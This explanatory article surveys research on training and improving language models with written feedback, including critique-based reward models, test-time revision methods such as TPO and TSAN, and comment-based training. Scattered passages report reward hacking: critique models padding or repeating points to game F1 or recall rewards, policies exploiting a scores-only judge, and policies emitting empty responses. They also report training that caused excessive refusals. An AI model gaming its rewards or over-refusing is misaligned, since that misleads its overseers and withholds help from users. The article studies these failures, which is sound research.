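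Unlike comments, ratings of separate qualities can be used to rank responses once someone chooses the weights. But each rating has its own scale, which annotators may use inconsistently, and a reward model trained on comparisons of each quality would have a separate prompt offset for each. Rating more qualities doesn't necessarily improve ranking. In the HelpSteer2-Preference experiments, the model trained on all five qualities did slightly worse than the one trained only on helpfulness.

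Somebody also has to choose in advance which qualities to rate. Wang and colleagues argue that this works for tasks with clear rules, such as writing database queries, where correct syntax and efficiency always matter. In role-play or open conversation, the quality that decides a comparison may not be on the list. Even a suitable rating leaves out details. For example, a score of 3 for accuracy doesn't show that the mistake is the word "higher".

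### A readable reason may not be the real one

A reward model can pick the better response and give a bad reason for it, even though written critiques seem easier to trust than scores because people can read the reasons. In an example from Wang and colleagues, two responses explain the causes of the French Revolution. The model rates both as factually correct and ranks one higher for its better structure. The human annotator prefers the same response, but does so because the other one blames the revolution mainly on the weakness of Louis XVI.

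Models that write critiques are often trained only on whether their verdict is correct. With two possible verdicts, a guess is right half the time, even if the critique is wrong. This is less of a problem in mathematics, where a wrong method rarely leads to the right answer. Wang and colleagues found very few correct mathematical answers with invalid reasoning.

To measure the problem, they compared models' critiques with those written by HelpSteer3's annotators. Another language model listed the main points in each critique and counted the matches. The comparison uses the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's points that match a human point) with recall (the share of the human's points that the model found):

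F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the human makes two points and the model makes four, one of which matches one of the human's, precision is 25%, recall is 50% and F1 is 0.33.

| Model | Correct verdicts with a faulty critique |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.6% |
| RM-R1, 7 billion parameters | 44.2% |

These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The measure may also exaggerate the problem, because two people can prefer the same response for different good reasons. When the human critique names a fatal error, the scoring instructions exclude the critique's other points. A model that finds this error and adds two other important points therefore gets an F1 of exactly 0.5, which does not meet the threshold that Wang and colleagues use in training.

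They checked the measure on 49 critiques they had labelled by hand. With Gemini 2.5 Pro doing the matching, the measure agreed with 45 of the labels. Asked directly whether each critique was correct, Gemini agreed with only 36, so the human critique clearly helps. But four errors in 49 is an error rate of about 8%, which is large enough to matter when the result being measured is 26%.

### Training on human critiques

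Wang and colleagues then used the same comparison to train a reward model with GRPO. Each attempt at judging a pair receives one of these rewards:

- −1 if the output has the wrong format
- 0 if the verdict is wrong
- 1 if the verdict is right but the critique has an F1 of 0.5 or less
- 1 + λ if the verdict is right and the critique has an F1 above 0.5

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5, four correct verdicts might receive rewards of 1, 1, 1.5 and 1.5. If the reward depended on the verdict alone, all four would receive the same reward and the model would learn nothing from them.

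Human critiques are expensive, and only 36,255 of the 164,062 training pairs had them. For the rest, a second model called MetaRM takes the prompt, both responses and the critique, and predicts the reward. MetaRM is trained on the pairs that have human critiques, and its training continues throughout the process because the critiques it evaluates keep changing. So the method starts with written feedback but reduces it to a single number.

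The table shows average accuracy on seven sets of preference pairs.

| Reward model | Output | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 8 billion parameters | Score | 68.7% |
| INF-ORM, 70 billion | Score | 71.8% |
| Wang and colleagues, 7 billion, verdicts only | Critique and verdict | 61.6% |
| Wang and colleagues, 7 billion, verdicts and critiques | Critique and verdict | 63.4% |
| Wang and colleagues, 32 billion, verdicts and critiques | Critique and verdict | 73.0% |

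Rewarding good critiques improved the smaller model on all seven sets. Wang and colleagues report its average as 64.8%, but their seven results average 63.4%, so the gain is 1.9 points instead of 3.2. The smaller model still did worse than Skywork's model of similar size, which produces no written critiques. The 32-billion-parameter model did slightly better than the much larger INF-ORM, though the two also differ in training data and starting models.

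They also used the two smaller reward models to train policies. The policy trained with the critique-based model won 52% of comparisons and lost 39%, averaged over four LLM judges. This difference is larger than one would expect from the accuracy figures, but it comes from one pair of policies after only 100 training steps.

The model's critiques also used a wider vocabulary, with 4,436 different adjectives and verbs compared with 1,633 for the version trained on verdicts alone. Words such as "incorrect" and "unrelated" became more common, while "comprehensive" and "clear" became rarer. Wang and colleagues see this as a move from superficial praise to specific criticism. They also report that fewer correct verdicts came with faulty critiques. This is better evidence that the critiques improved, because a critique can use varied words and still be wrong.

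Rewards for text can be hacked like any other reward. When Wang and colleagues rewarded recall alone, the model listed as many criticisms as it could, since extra points were not penalised. With F1 as the reward, long training runs eventually produced critiques that kept repeating the same point, and the verdicts got worse. So they told the model that does the matching to score repetitive critiques zero.

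A model's critique may match the human one without being the reason for its verdict. The model could choose the longer response because of its length, then write the objection a person would probably raise against the shorter one. Comparing critiques can't detect this. A better test would be to correct the fault named in the critique, change nothing else and ask for a new verdict. If the model rejects the friendly pasta reply because of the word "higher", it should judge that reply more favourably when the word is changed to "lower".

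## How is written feedback used to improve an answer without retraining?

A language model can use a comment straight away by rewriting its answer in response. The model's weights stay the same, so only that answer benefits. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) credits Self-Refine (2023) with establishing the basic loop, in which a model criticises its own answer and then rewrites it.

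A model that checks its own work may miss the mistakes it made while writing. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Preference Optimization*, therefore add a second opinion from a reward model. Their method, TPO, works as follows:

1. The language model writes five responses to the prompt.
2. The reward model scores them.
3. The language model reads the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses and explains why one beat the other.
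4. It turns the explanation into instructions for improving the better response.
5. It writes five new responses that follow the instructions, and the reward model scores these too.

The next round repeats from step 3, using the best and worst of all the responses so far. After the last round, TPO returns the highest-scoring response. Li and colleagues call the explanation a "textual loss" and the instructions a "textual gradient", by analogy with ordinary training, but the method calculates no derivatives and changes only the text that the model reads.

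### Getting water in the desert

In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the question is how to get water in the desert. The lowest-scoring response suggests digging a hole or collecting morning dew. The highest-scoring one describes wells, rainwater, natural springs, desalination and nets that catch fog.

According to the model's explanation, the short response is oversimplified and the long one's detail is a strength. The instructions that follow are to add real examples, the limitations of each method, further advice and references. The new response mentions Bedouin wells and Saudi desalination plants and recommends water-efficient appliances.

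The revision followed two of the four instructions by adding examples and advice, but it added no references and nothing new about limitations. The advice about appliances is of little use to a thirsty traveller. The instructions dealt only with the better response, so the revision still leaves out morning dew, even though it can work according to the explanation.

### What the reward model contributes

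In another example, four responses to a question about robotics courses scored −6.5, −5.2, −0.3 and −3.5, so TPO compared the third (the highest) with the first (the lowest). In later rounds too, TPO uses only the order of scores for a single prompt, so the prompt offset doesn't affect the comparison, as with best-of-n.

The language model is told which response won but not the scores, so its explanation of why is a guess. If the longer desert response won only because of its length, feedback praising its detail would probably make the revision even longer.

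Showing the model a worse response alongside the best one seems to help. As a control, Li and colleagues had the model criticise and improve the best response so far without showing it a worse one. Both methods raised the reward model's scores, but TPO raised them more from the second round onwards. The control made little difference for models already trained on preferences.

### Gains after two rounds

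Li and colleagues tested two 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and the 22-billion-parameter Mistral Small. The first Llama model had learned from example answers but not from preferences. The table shows results after two rounds, in percent. Arena-Hard is a set of difficult user questions on which a judge compares each response with one from GPT-4. MATH-500 contains competition mathematics problems.

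| Model | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | Arena-Hard | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no preference training | 16.8 | 27.8 | 44.1 | 61.8 |
| The same, with TPO | 40.5 | 33.0 | 69.7 | 71.2 |
| The same, trained with DPO | 23.1 | 32.3 | 50.4 | 63.4 |
| Llama Instruct | 34.9 | 36.9 | 59.0 | 66.4 |
| The same, with TPO | 48.5 | 39.1 | 69.5 | 71.6 |
| Mistral Small | 38.5 | 45.7 | 53.8 | 57.6 |
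| The same, with TPO | 60.5 | 53.4 | 72.2 | 62.2 |

The DPO row is a useful comparison because that model's training pairs were selected using the same reward model. TPO did better on every measure, but it had 15 responses to choose from, while the DPO model gave only one.

Much of the gain on AlpacaEval seems to come from longer answers. The first Llama model's raw win rate rose by 23.7 points, but its length-corrected win rate rose by only 5.2. The mathematics results are more convincing, since a longer answer is no more likely to be correct. However, some of the 4.6 to 9.4 point gain in mathematics may come from picking the best of 15 answers rather than from the criticism.

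More rounds brought smaller improvements. With five rounds of 20 responses each, the first Llama model reached 77.5% on Arena-Hard, but its 71.8% on MATH-500 was barely above its result after two small rounds.

TPO also depends on a model that can follow criticism. When Li and colleagues tried Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the average score of its new responses fell from round to round. Because TPO keeps the earlier responses, the final answer can't score lower than the best original, but the extra rounds wasted computation.

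It is less clear whether giving criticism or following it is harder. *PrefPO* (2026) describes a related method that improves prompts by comparing outputs. In its tests, the ability of the model that rewrote the prompt mattered more than that of the model that compared the outputs. Tayal and colleagues instead think the main bottleneck when a model reviews itself is the quality of the criticism, since a separately trained critic improves the model's reasoning. Both could be right, because comparing two outputs is probably easier than finding a mistake in one.

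### Combining several responses

TPO builds on one good response, so it can overlook good ideas in the others. Mo, Ruan and colleagues (2026) try to combine ideas from several responses in *Textual Self-Attention Network* (TSAN). In their method, the language model analyses the strengths and weaknesses of each of the four highest-scoring responses. It then uses this analysis to write a combined response, criticises the result and produces four revisions. The four best responses found so far go into the next round.

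TSAN is named after attention, the calculation that language models use to weigh different parts of their input, but it calculates no such weights. Its "attention score" is a written analysis. The reward model's scores still determine which responses the language model combines, so a good idea, such as the morning dew, can still be lost if it appears in a low-scoring response.

Mo and colleagues ran both methods for five rounds. The table shows their results for the first Llama model and for gpt-oss 20B, an open model from OpenAI. Arena-Hard 2 is a newer version of the benchmark and uses a different opponent, so its figures cannot be compared with those in the previous table.

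| Model | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | Arena-Hard 2 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no preference training | 4.9 | 3.0 | 5.5 | 22.0 |
| With TPO | 22.2 | 18.3 | 6.0 | 32.0 |
| With TSAN | 17.1 | 18.6 | 8.5 | 28.2 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 70.3 | 61.6 | 72.5 | 96.0 |
| With TPO | 72.7 | 63.9 | 75.2 | 95.0 |
| With TSAN | 75.9 | 67.9 | 82.8 | 97.6 |

On Llama, TPO did better than TSAN at mathematics and in raw win rate, but worse on Arena-Hard 2. On gpt-oss, TSAN did better in every comparison. TSAN also raised the reward scores of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, on which TPO had failed in Li and colleagues' tests. Mo and colleagues suggest that weak models are better at comparing concrete answers than at acting on abstract criticism.

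These experiments give some independent support for TPO, since Mo and colleagues also found large gains on Llama. But the models' scores before revision were far below those Li and colleagues reported. Mo and colleagues compressed the Llama models to about 4 bits per weight, which can reduce accuracy. They don't list Mistral Small as compressed, though, and it solved only 27.6% of MATH-500 before revision, compared with 57.6% in the earlier tests, so something else about the set-up must differ.

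On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, TPO lowered gpt-oss 20B's average reward from 1.63 to 1.44, and TSAN lowered Qwen-3-Plus's from 2.47 to 1.96. These drops are hard to explain. Both methods return the highest-scoring response they have found, and the same reward model provides the final score, so a drop should hardly be possible.

Combining responses can also make them worse to read. In one of Mo and colleagues' examples, the prompt invites a conversation about love and consciousness, and the first responses are friendly openings. After one round, TSAN's instructions have leaked into a new response, which mentions relationships "analyzed by the attention mechanism" and includes a summary of its own key features.

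### The cost compared with best-of-n

Best-of-n is the natural alternative to TPO, because it uses the same reward model and devotes all its computation to generating new responses. Li and colleagues compared the two on 100 prompts from AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and Anthropic's data, with GPT-4 as the judge. With 15 responses, TPO won 65.2% of comparisons against best-of-30 and 57.5% against best-of-60.

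The comparison between TPO and best-of-30 did not match computation or response length. Two rounds of TPO require two explanations and two sets of instructions as well as 15 responses, or 19 pieces of text in all. TPO therefore probably generated less text than best-of-30, although it also had to read its earlier responses. The reported figures are plain win rates, which don't adjust for length, so the judge may have favoured TPO's answers partly for their length.

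A second comparison also favours revision. Four rounds with 5 responses at a time reached about the same reward score as two rounds with 15 at a time, but used 25 responses instead of 45, counting the initial ones. The reward model that guided the search also measured the result, so this shows that revision finds high-scoring answers efficiently, but not necessarily that those answers are good.

Li and colleagues estimate that TPO uses 9.3 PFLOPs per prompt, where one PFLOP is a million billion arithmetic operations. A 70-billion-parameter model needs about 0.57 PFLOPs to process 4,096 tokens, the maximum length in their estimate, assuming the usual two operations per parameter for each token. TPO therefore uses about as much computation as 16 responses of that length. Mo and colleagues put TSAN at 11.78 PFLOPs, 27% more than TPO.

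Both groups point out that this is tiny compared with the 72,840 PFLOPs needed to train the DPO model. But training happens once, while TPO runs on every prompt. After roughly 8,000 prompts, TPO has used more computation than training would have, and a popular chatbot receives that many very quickly. TPO makes more sense for occasional, important questions, or when the desired behaviour changes too often to justify retraining.

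TPO is also slower than best-of-n. A developer with enough hardware can generate all n responses at once, while two rounds of TPO take seven steps that must happen one after another.

### Criticism without outside evidence

Removing the reward model gives a stricter test of whether criticism itself helps. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared Self-Refine, using three rounds of criticism, with majority voting, where the model answers a question several times and the most common answer is chosen. Both methods generated the same number of tokens. The test used Qwen2.5 models of three sizes and 150 questions from each of two mathematics benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

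| Model and problems | One attempt | Self-Refine | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, GSM8K | 72.0 | 72.0 | 78.3 |
| 1.5 billion, MATH-500 | 47.3 | 47.3 | 53.6 |
| 3 billion, GSM8K | 83.3 | 83.3 | 88.1 |
| 3 billion, MATH-500 | 61.3 | 58.7 | 63.7 |
| 7 billion, GSM8K | 88.7 | 88.7 | 92.3 |
| 7 billion, MATH-500 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 73.0 |

Self-Refine used about five or six times as many tokens as a single attempt, but it never raised accuracy and lowered it once. It trailed voting by 3.6 to 6.3 points, and three of the six differences were statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. The models were small. Voting also needs answers that a program can match, so it can't choose between essays.

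Stronger models gain little too. Yang, Li and colleagues tested one round of criticism and revision on two current low-cost models in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026). On 60 mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 46 correct answers to 48, but one of the two gains came from filling in an empty response. Qwen3-Next went from 31 to 30. On 100 programming problems, DeepSeek had one fewer correct answer after revision, and Qwen3-Next's total did not change.

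Yang and colleagues measured the cost of every call in dollars, so methods can be compared at nearly equal cost. DeepSeek's revisions cost 9.6 cents per mathematics problem and gave 48 correct answers, while generating two answers cost 9.8 cents and gave 47. But their rule for choosing between two answers kept the first whenever they disagreed, so the second had little chance to help. Generating three answers and letting the model choose among them cost 17.6 cents and gave 52 correct answers.

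Regular self-review made DeepSeek worse at carrying out tasks in apps. It completed 78 of 160 tasks without reviews, but only 55 when it stopped every two steps to criticise its progress. With reviews, it completed 11 tasks that it had failed without them, but failed 34 that it had completed without them.

Revision works better when the feedback contains new facts. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a language model wrote code that rewards a small agent for progress in simple grid games, then revised the code using measurements from the agent's training. The comparison method wrote three versions independently and kept the best, with the same total amount of training. Revision reached 97.6% on one game and 86.7% on another, compared with 92.3% and 60.1% for the best of three. Both methods reached 24.3% on the third game.

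Error messages, test results and search results can provide similar evidence for ordinary answers. Tayal and colleagues warn that a model may still misidentify the cause of a correctly reported error.

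## How is a model trained on written feedback?

To make the improvement from a comment permanent, a developer has to change the policy's weights, and training changes them only by raising or lowering the probability of some text. The developer therefore has to turn each comment into something training can use, such as an example to imitate or a score.

### Training on the revised answer

The simplest recipe is to revise an answer according to a comment and then train on the revision. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, tried this on summaries of Reddit posts:

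1. InstructGPT, with 175 billion parameters, summarises a post.
2. A person writes a comment on the summary.
3. InstructGPT writes 20 revisions that try to follow the comment.
4. A program compares the embeddings of the revisions with the embedding of the comment and keeps the most similar revision.
5. GPT-3 learns to produce that revision from the post alone.

The last step doesn't use the comment, so the finished model can write better summaries without one. The method also has no reward model, and its only score is the similarity in step 4. This works because comments often describe the ideal text. For example, "Mention that she had already apologised" resembles a summary that mentions the apology. Similarity is less reliable when a comment asks for something to be removed, because "Leave out the part about the dog" may resemble a summary that keeps the dog.

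The experiment used only 100 comments. Human evaluators then compared the models' summaries of 100 new posts with the Reddit users' own.

| Model | Win rate against human summaries |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 19% |
| InstructGPT | 35% |
| GPT-3 trained on InstructGPT's first summaries | 44% |
| GPT-3 trained on the revisions | 51% |

Most of GPT-3's improvement came from imitating InstructGPT's summaries, whether or not InstructGPT had used comments to write them. The model trained on revisions beat the one trained on first summaries 57% of the time, with a standard error of 5 points, so its lead could be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that comments improved the summaries themselves. Evaluators preferred the chosen revision to the first summary 67% of the time, and revisions included points from the comment in 72% of cases, compared with 15% when InstructGPT revised without seeing the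 comment.

A follow-up, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), got different results with 100 examples. The researchers had written the comments themselves in the first experiment, while the follow-up used many annotators, whose comments were more diverse. The follow-up suggests that this difference explains why choosing revisions by similarity had worked so well before.

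The method also needs a model that can follow comments. Scheurer and colleagues asked GPT-3 models to delete up to three named offensive words from a sentence. The largest model produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time, compared with 8.7% for one with about 6.7 billion parameters and about 1% for the two smallest. Small models have improved since then, and most of the later experiments use models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

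### Giving the revised answer first

A model trained by imitation can't learn from a revision that fails. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, therefore combine comments with a reward between 0 and 1 for each answer. In their first method, self-distillation, the policy answers a prompt, receives a comment on its answer and tries again. The update then changes the probability of the second answer given the prompt alone. The policy acts as its own teacher, and the teacher's only advantage is access to the comment.

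Ordinary reinforcement learning over both attempts can make the policy better at using comments without improving its first answer. This is a problem because comments are usually unavailable after deployment.

Song and colleagues use the mean reward of the first answers as the baseline, whereas GRPO would use the mean of the second answers. Suppose two of eight first answers are correct, and all eight are correct after the comments. With GRPO's baseline of 1, every advantage would be zero, and the policy would learn nothing even though the comments had fixed every wrong answer. With the first answers' baseline of 0.25, each correct revision has an advantage of 0.75, and a failed one would have −0.25.

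A second problem is that the policy wrote the revision with the comment in view, while the update concerns its probability without the comment. An exact correction would multiply each update by

P(revision | prompt) / P(revision | prompt, first answer, comment)

This ratio is a product over all the tokens, so it can become extreme. If each of 200 tokens is 5% less likely without the comment, the ratio is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 28,500. A few revisions with larger ratios would then dominate training. Song and colleagues leave out the correction. This biases the updates, but it made training more stable and improved the results.

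### Predicting the comment

Their second method, feedback modelling, trains the policy to predict the comment as well as to earn rewards. It adds this loss, multiplied by a weight, to ordinary reinforcement learning over both attempts:

loss = −log P(comment | prompt, answer)

To predict the feedback "Water boils at a lower temperature in the mountains, not a higher one", the policy has to identify the error in the friendly reply about pasta. The same weights write the answers, so learning to recognise a mistake may help the policy stop making it, even though the loss doesn't directly train it to avoid the mistake.

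Written feedback has an advantage over rewards because the model can still learn from failed answers. If a policy solves one puzzle in 1,000, nearly every group of answers gets identical rewards, but every failure can still receive a comment. Song and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified policy that learns from a fixed set of answers. With rewards alone, the number of samples needed is inversely proportional to the pass rate. Predicting comments avoids this limit if the comments are varied enough.

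Both methods were tested on Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives results for the model's first answer, written without any comment. The two-attempt version of GRPO also received the comments during training. LitBench and WritingBench are writing tests in which an LLM judge scores answers from 1 to 10.

| Test | Before training | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
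|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix (puzzle) | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path (puzzle) | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH-500 | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 2.5% | 4.2% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| LitBench | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

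The gains are large on two of the puzzles and modest in mathematics. With another set of training problems, the two methods beat one-attempt GRPO on MATH-500 by only 2 and 4 points. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so a lead of 1.6 points is about half a problem. Song and colleagues conclude that only showing comments to the policy does little to improve its first answers. This fits most of the results but not Binary Matrix, where GRPO with two attempts did almost as well as the new methods.

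They also compared their methods with Feedback Descent, which uses comments to improve text without changing the model's weights. It achieved almost nothing on the puzzles but scored 8.25 on LitBench, close to feedback modelling's score.

The comments came from a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, about 30 times as many as the policy, so some of the gain may be knowledge passed from a large model to a small one. When Song and colleagues replaced each comment with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct, self-distillation did worse, so the content of the comments mattered. But it would also do worse if the comments had helped by passing on hints from a stronger model. None of the baselines in the table learned from the large model's own answers, so the table doesn't show whether learning from comments works better than copying those answers.

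Both methods still depend on numerical rewards. In self-distillation, the reward determines whether an update makes a revision more or less likely, and feedback modelling supplements reward-based training.

### When the comments are wrong

A policy that learns from comments may also learn to follow bad ones, a risk Tayal and colleagues warn of in methods that keep the full comment in training. Wrong comments might also make training itself worse.

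*More Than a Score* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from product recommendation. Its policy predicts what an Amazon customer will buy next, and a larger language model plays the customer and comments on each suggestion. In one example, the simulated customer objects to *Twilight* because it prefers "less romance and more adventure", and the policy suggests *The Lightning Thief* instead. GRPO then trains the policy on the original and revised suggestions together. The reward depends on whether the suggestion matches the customer's actual next purchase, with a larger penalty for wrong suggestions to which the policy gave a high probability. The simulated customer is needed only during training.

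For phones and accessories, the policy's top ten suggestions included the right product 5.25% of the time, compared with 4.77% for a method that trained the same starting model without comments, but training took 47% longer.

Chen and colleagues then replaced each comment with one written for another customer, chosen at random, about the same product. The resulting policy did worse than one trained without comments. The swapped comments were fluent and described the right product, so a reader who didn't know the customer would have had no reason to doubt them. Comments that said only "I like it" or "I do not like it" made little difference.

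The harm occurred even though every revision also received a reward based on a real purchase. A reward can make a bad revision less likely, but it can't provide the good revision that a better comment might have led to.

### Putting the comment before the prompt

A model can also be trained on written feedback without revised answers. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) place the comment before the prompt and train the model to produce the answer that received it. This makes both pasta replies useful examples. The model learns to write the rude reply when the comment is "Correct, but insulting" and the friendly one when it is "Nice tone, but the explanation is wrong". After training, the developer places "Correct and polite" before every prompt.

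Luo and colleagues hope the model can combine qualities it has mostly seen separately. They compare this to image generators, which can draw a banana surfing on the ocean after learning from captions of more ordinary scenes.

The trained model should follow Bayes' rule:

P(answer | prompt, comment) ∝ P(answer | prompt) × P(comment | prompt, answer)

Suppose the starting model gives a rude but accurate reply 45% of the time, a friendly but false one 45% of the time, and a polite, accurate one 10% of the time. The commenter would write "Correct and polite" about 2% of the time for each of the first two kinds and 90% of the time for the third. Multiplying each kind's frequency by its chance of getting that comment gives 0.009, 0.009 and 0.09. The last is 83% of the total, so asking for an answer that is "Correct and polite" raises the share of polite, accurate replies from 10% to 83%.

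Luo and colleagues show that this is also the best policy under a KL penalty with β = 1 if the reward is log P(comment | prompt, answer). The log-sigmoid score has the same form, but training on pairs of answers and comments approximates the same policy without calculating the reward. There is also no prompt offset to remove. If the commenter is half as likely to praise every answer to a particular prompt, the factor of one half cancels.

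They also argue that numerical rewards are unbalanced across tasks because praise is easier to earn on simple mathematics than on difficult programming. GRPO already removes much of this imbalance by subtracting each prompt's mean, so the argument is stronger against methods that use a single baseline. Comments don't solve the problem entirely, because if answers to hard programming prompts rarely earn praise, the model sees few examples of praised code. The mathematical result covers only comments that can occur in the training data for a given prompt, and for other comments the outcome depends on how well the model generalises.

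A second stage of training provides more examples. The model is asked for an answer that would earn a positive comment, such as "Correct and polite". The commenter then reviews the answer, and the model trains on the answer paired with the new comment. If the answer is false, the model learns to associate it with the criticism it received.

Luo and colleagues report that in pilot experiments, their method matched or beat GRPO and rejection sampling fine-tuning, which trains on selected high-scoring responses. Their method uses no scores, automatic checks or filtering in training. If the commenter regularly praises false answers, the model therefore learns to associate "Correct" with false answers too, and there is no separate reward to correct this.

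### Training the commenter

A comment can be correct and still not help the policy improve its answer. *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (Singh, Sredharan and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains the commenter as well as the policy. The policy answers, the commenter responds, and the policy revises. A program then checks the revision, and both models receive a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't, even if the comment was correct.

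Singh and colleagues describe this as a bilevel problem, in which one optimisation is nested inside another. The commenter is trained to produce the comments that would work best once the policy had fully adapted to them. Both models are trained to maximise the same reward, so the ideal solution is the same as if they were optimised together without the nesting. The bilevel version changes the path that training takes by adding a penalty for the gap between the current policy and a fully adapted one.

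The table shows how much each part contributed to performance on MATH-500 for Llama 3.2 models with 1 billion parameters. In the second row, the policy received the same general advice, such as to think carefully, on every problem.

| Commenter | Policy | Final accuracy | Gain from revising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Untrained | 35.4% | 9.6 points |
| Fixed advice | Trained | 39.6% | 7.4 points |
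| Trained | Untrained | 38.0% | 8.8 points |
| Trained, no penalty | Trained, no penalty | 41.8% | 9.6 points |
| Trained, with penalty | Trained, with penalty | 46.6% | 11.4 points |

Training both models helps, and the penalty adds almost 5 points. But these figures appear to measure accuracy after revision. Subtracting the gain from revision suggests that the best system's first answers were correct only 35.2% of the time, slightly less than the 36.6% for a policy trained with ordinary GRPO. Unlike the methods of Song and colleagues, this one seems to need its commenter at deployment.

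That may be acceptable, because a policy and commenter totalling 2 billion parameters outperformed a single 3-billion-parameter policy trained with GRPO, by 46.6% to 41.4%. The pair took 9.7 seconds per answer, compared with 8.3 for the single policy. A single 1-billion-parameter model trained to do both jobs reached 46.8%, so the commenter doesn't have to be a separate model.

Singh and colleagues also report a large gain on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, where models with 8 billion parameters reached 56.3%, compared with 44.6% with fixed advice. On AIME 2024, one revision raised a small Qwen3 model's accuracy from 6.7% to 13.3%, but that is only four problems solved instead of two. Repeated revision soon stops helping. On MATH-500, the same model's accuracy rose from 62.4% to 70.2% after one revision and 71.6% after two, then fell slightly.

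The method removes the cost of collecting comments from people, but only for tasks where a program can check the answer. A comment that simply gives the solution can earn the same reward as a helpful explanation, though the commenter is then just making a second attempt at the problem. An LLM judge rated the trained commenter's feedback 4.2 out of 5 for precision, relevance and usefulness, compared with 2.1 for the fixed advice. This rating doesn't show whether the commenter was explaining or giving solutions, since a comment that gives the right answer is also precise, relevant and useful.

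### Using comments to train a judge

Judging whether a short story is good takes an expert, because no program can check it, but reinforcement learning may need around 100,000 judgements. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) use a smaller number of expert comments to train a judge model, whose scores then train the policy. The policy eventually learns to get high scores without giving better answers, so the expert writes comments on its latest answers, and the judge learns from them before the policy's training continues.

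Qwen3-8B was trained to write stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was trained to plan experiments in AI alignment research. In both cases, the judge started as a copy of the policy. The table shows how much of the possible improvement each judge achieved, where 100% is the result of training directly on the expert's scores. It also shows how many times fewer expert judgements each method needed.

| Judge | Stories | Research plans |
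|---|---|---|
| Not taught by the expert | 8% | 39% |
| Given instructions based on the expert's comments | 35%, 50 times fewer | 35%, 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on a small set of comments and scores | 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on a larger set | 100%, 3 times fewer | 100% |

Better instructions helped the judge with stories but not with research plans, which it already judged fairly well. Fine-tuning worked much better on both tasks.

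To test whether the comments mattered, Ye and Benton trained another judge on the expert's scores alone, using as many examples as the largest fine-tuning run for stories. After every update, the policy learned to exploit this judge within 200 training steps. A judge trained on the comments alone did as well as one trained on both comments and scores, so the comments evidently contained most of the information the judge needed. The comparison with the scores-only judge is imperfect, though, because that judge produced a number directly, while the others wrote an assessment first.

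The experiment didn't measure any savings in human labour, because the "expert" was another language model (Claude Opus 4.1 for stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for research plans). The smallest fine-tuning run for stories began with 3,000 expert judgements and added 1,500 at each update. If a person spent ten minutes on each judgement, the first 3,000 would take 500 hours.

Scores are still essential, because the judge turns its assessment into a number for GRPO. The final results are also scores, given by the same expert used to train the judge. They show that the policy learned to write stories that this expert scores highly, but human readers may rate those stories differently. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice.

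### A corrected answer instead of a score

In *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling*, Zhou, Ji and colleagues (2025) avoid the cost of collecting written comments by using preference pairs, which developers already have. The chosen response in each pair shows how the rejected one could have been better. The researchers train a reward model to turn the rejected response into the chosen one, and to copy the chosen response unchanged. The model outputs a corrected response instead of a score.

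The policy's training still needs numbers, so Zhou and colleagues get them by comparing the response with the correction token by token. Suppose the friendly pasta reply says that water "boils at a higher temperature", and the reward model changes "higher" to "lower". Every token before the mistake gets +1. "Higher" gets −1, because the reward model would have written a different word. "Temperature" gets 0, because the reward model would also have written it after "higher". Unlike an ordinary score, these token scores show where the reply went wrong.

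Tests of this method used safety conversations and two kinds of summary, models with 2 and 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4 as the judge. Policies trained with the token scores beat those trained with an ordinary reward model in 76.9% of comparisons on average, and beat those trained with DPO in about 71%.

The method also reduced two common side effects, longer outputs and excessive refusals. In the dialogue summarisation data, the preferred summary was the longer one 61% of the time. Ordinary training increased the average length of the larger model's summaries from 147 to 164, while training with token scores left it at 145. In the safety conversations, ordinary training made the policies refuse too often. The larger model's average helpfulness score fell from −2.65 to −12.23 with ordinary training, but only to −4.03 with token scores. GPT-4 also judged the model's answers to be safer when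 it was trained with token scores.

Most of the benefit remained when Zhou and colleagues added up the token scores and gave the policy a single number for each response. This version beat ordinary training in about 73.5% of comparisons. Using a reward model that learned to write corrections therefore seems to matter more than showing the policy exactly where the mistake was.

The positive scores were necessary. With only negative scores, the smaller policy produced empty responses 68.5% of the time and the larger one 86% of the time, because an empty response has no wrong words to penalise.

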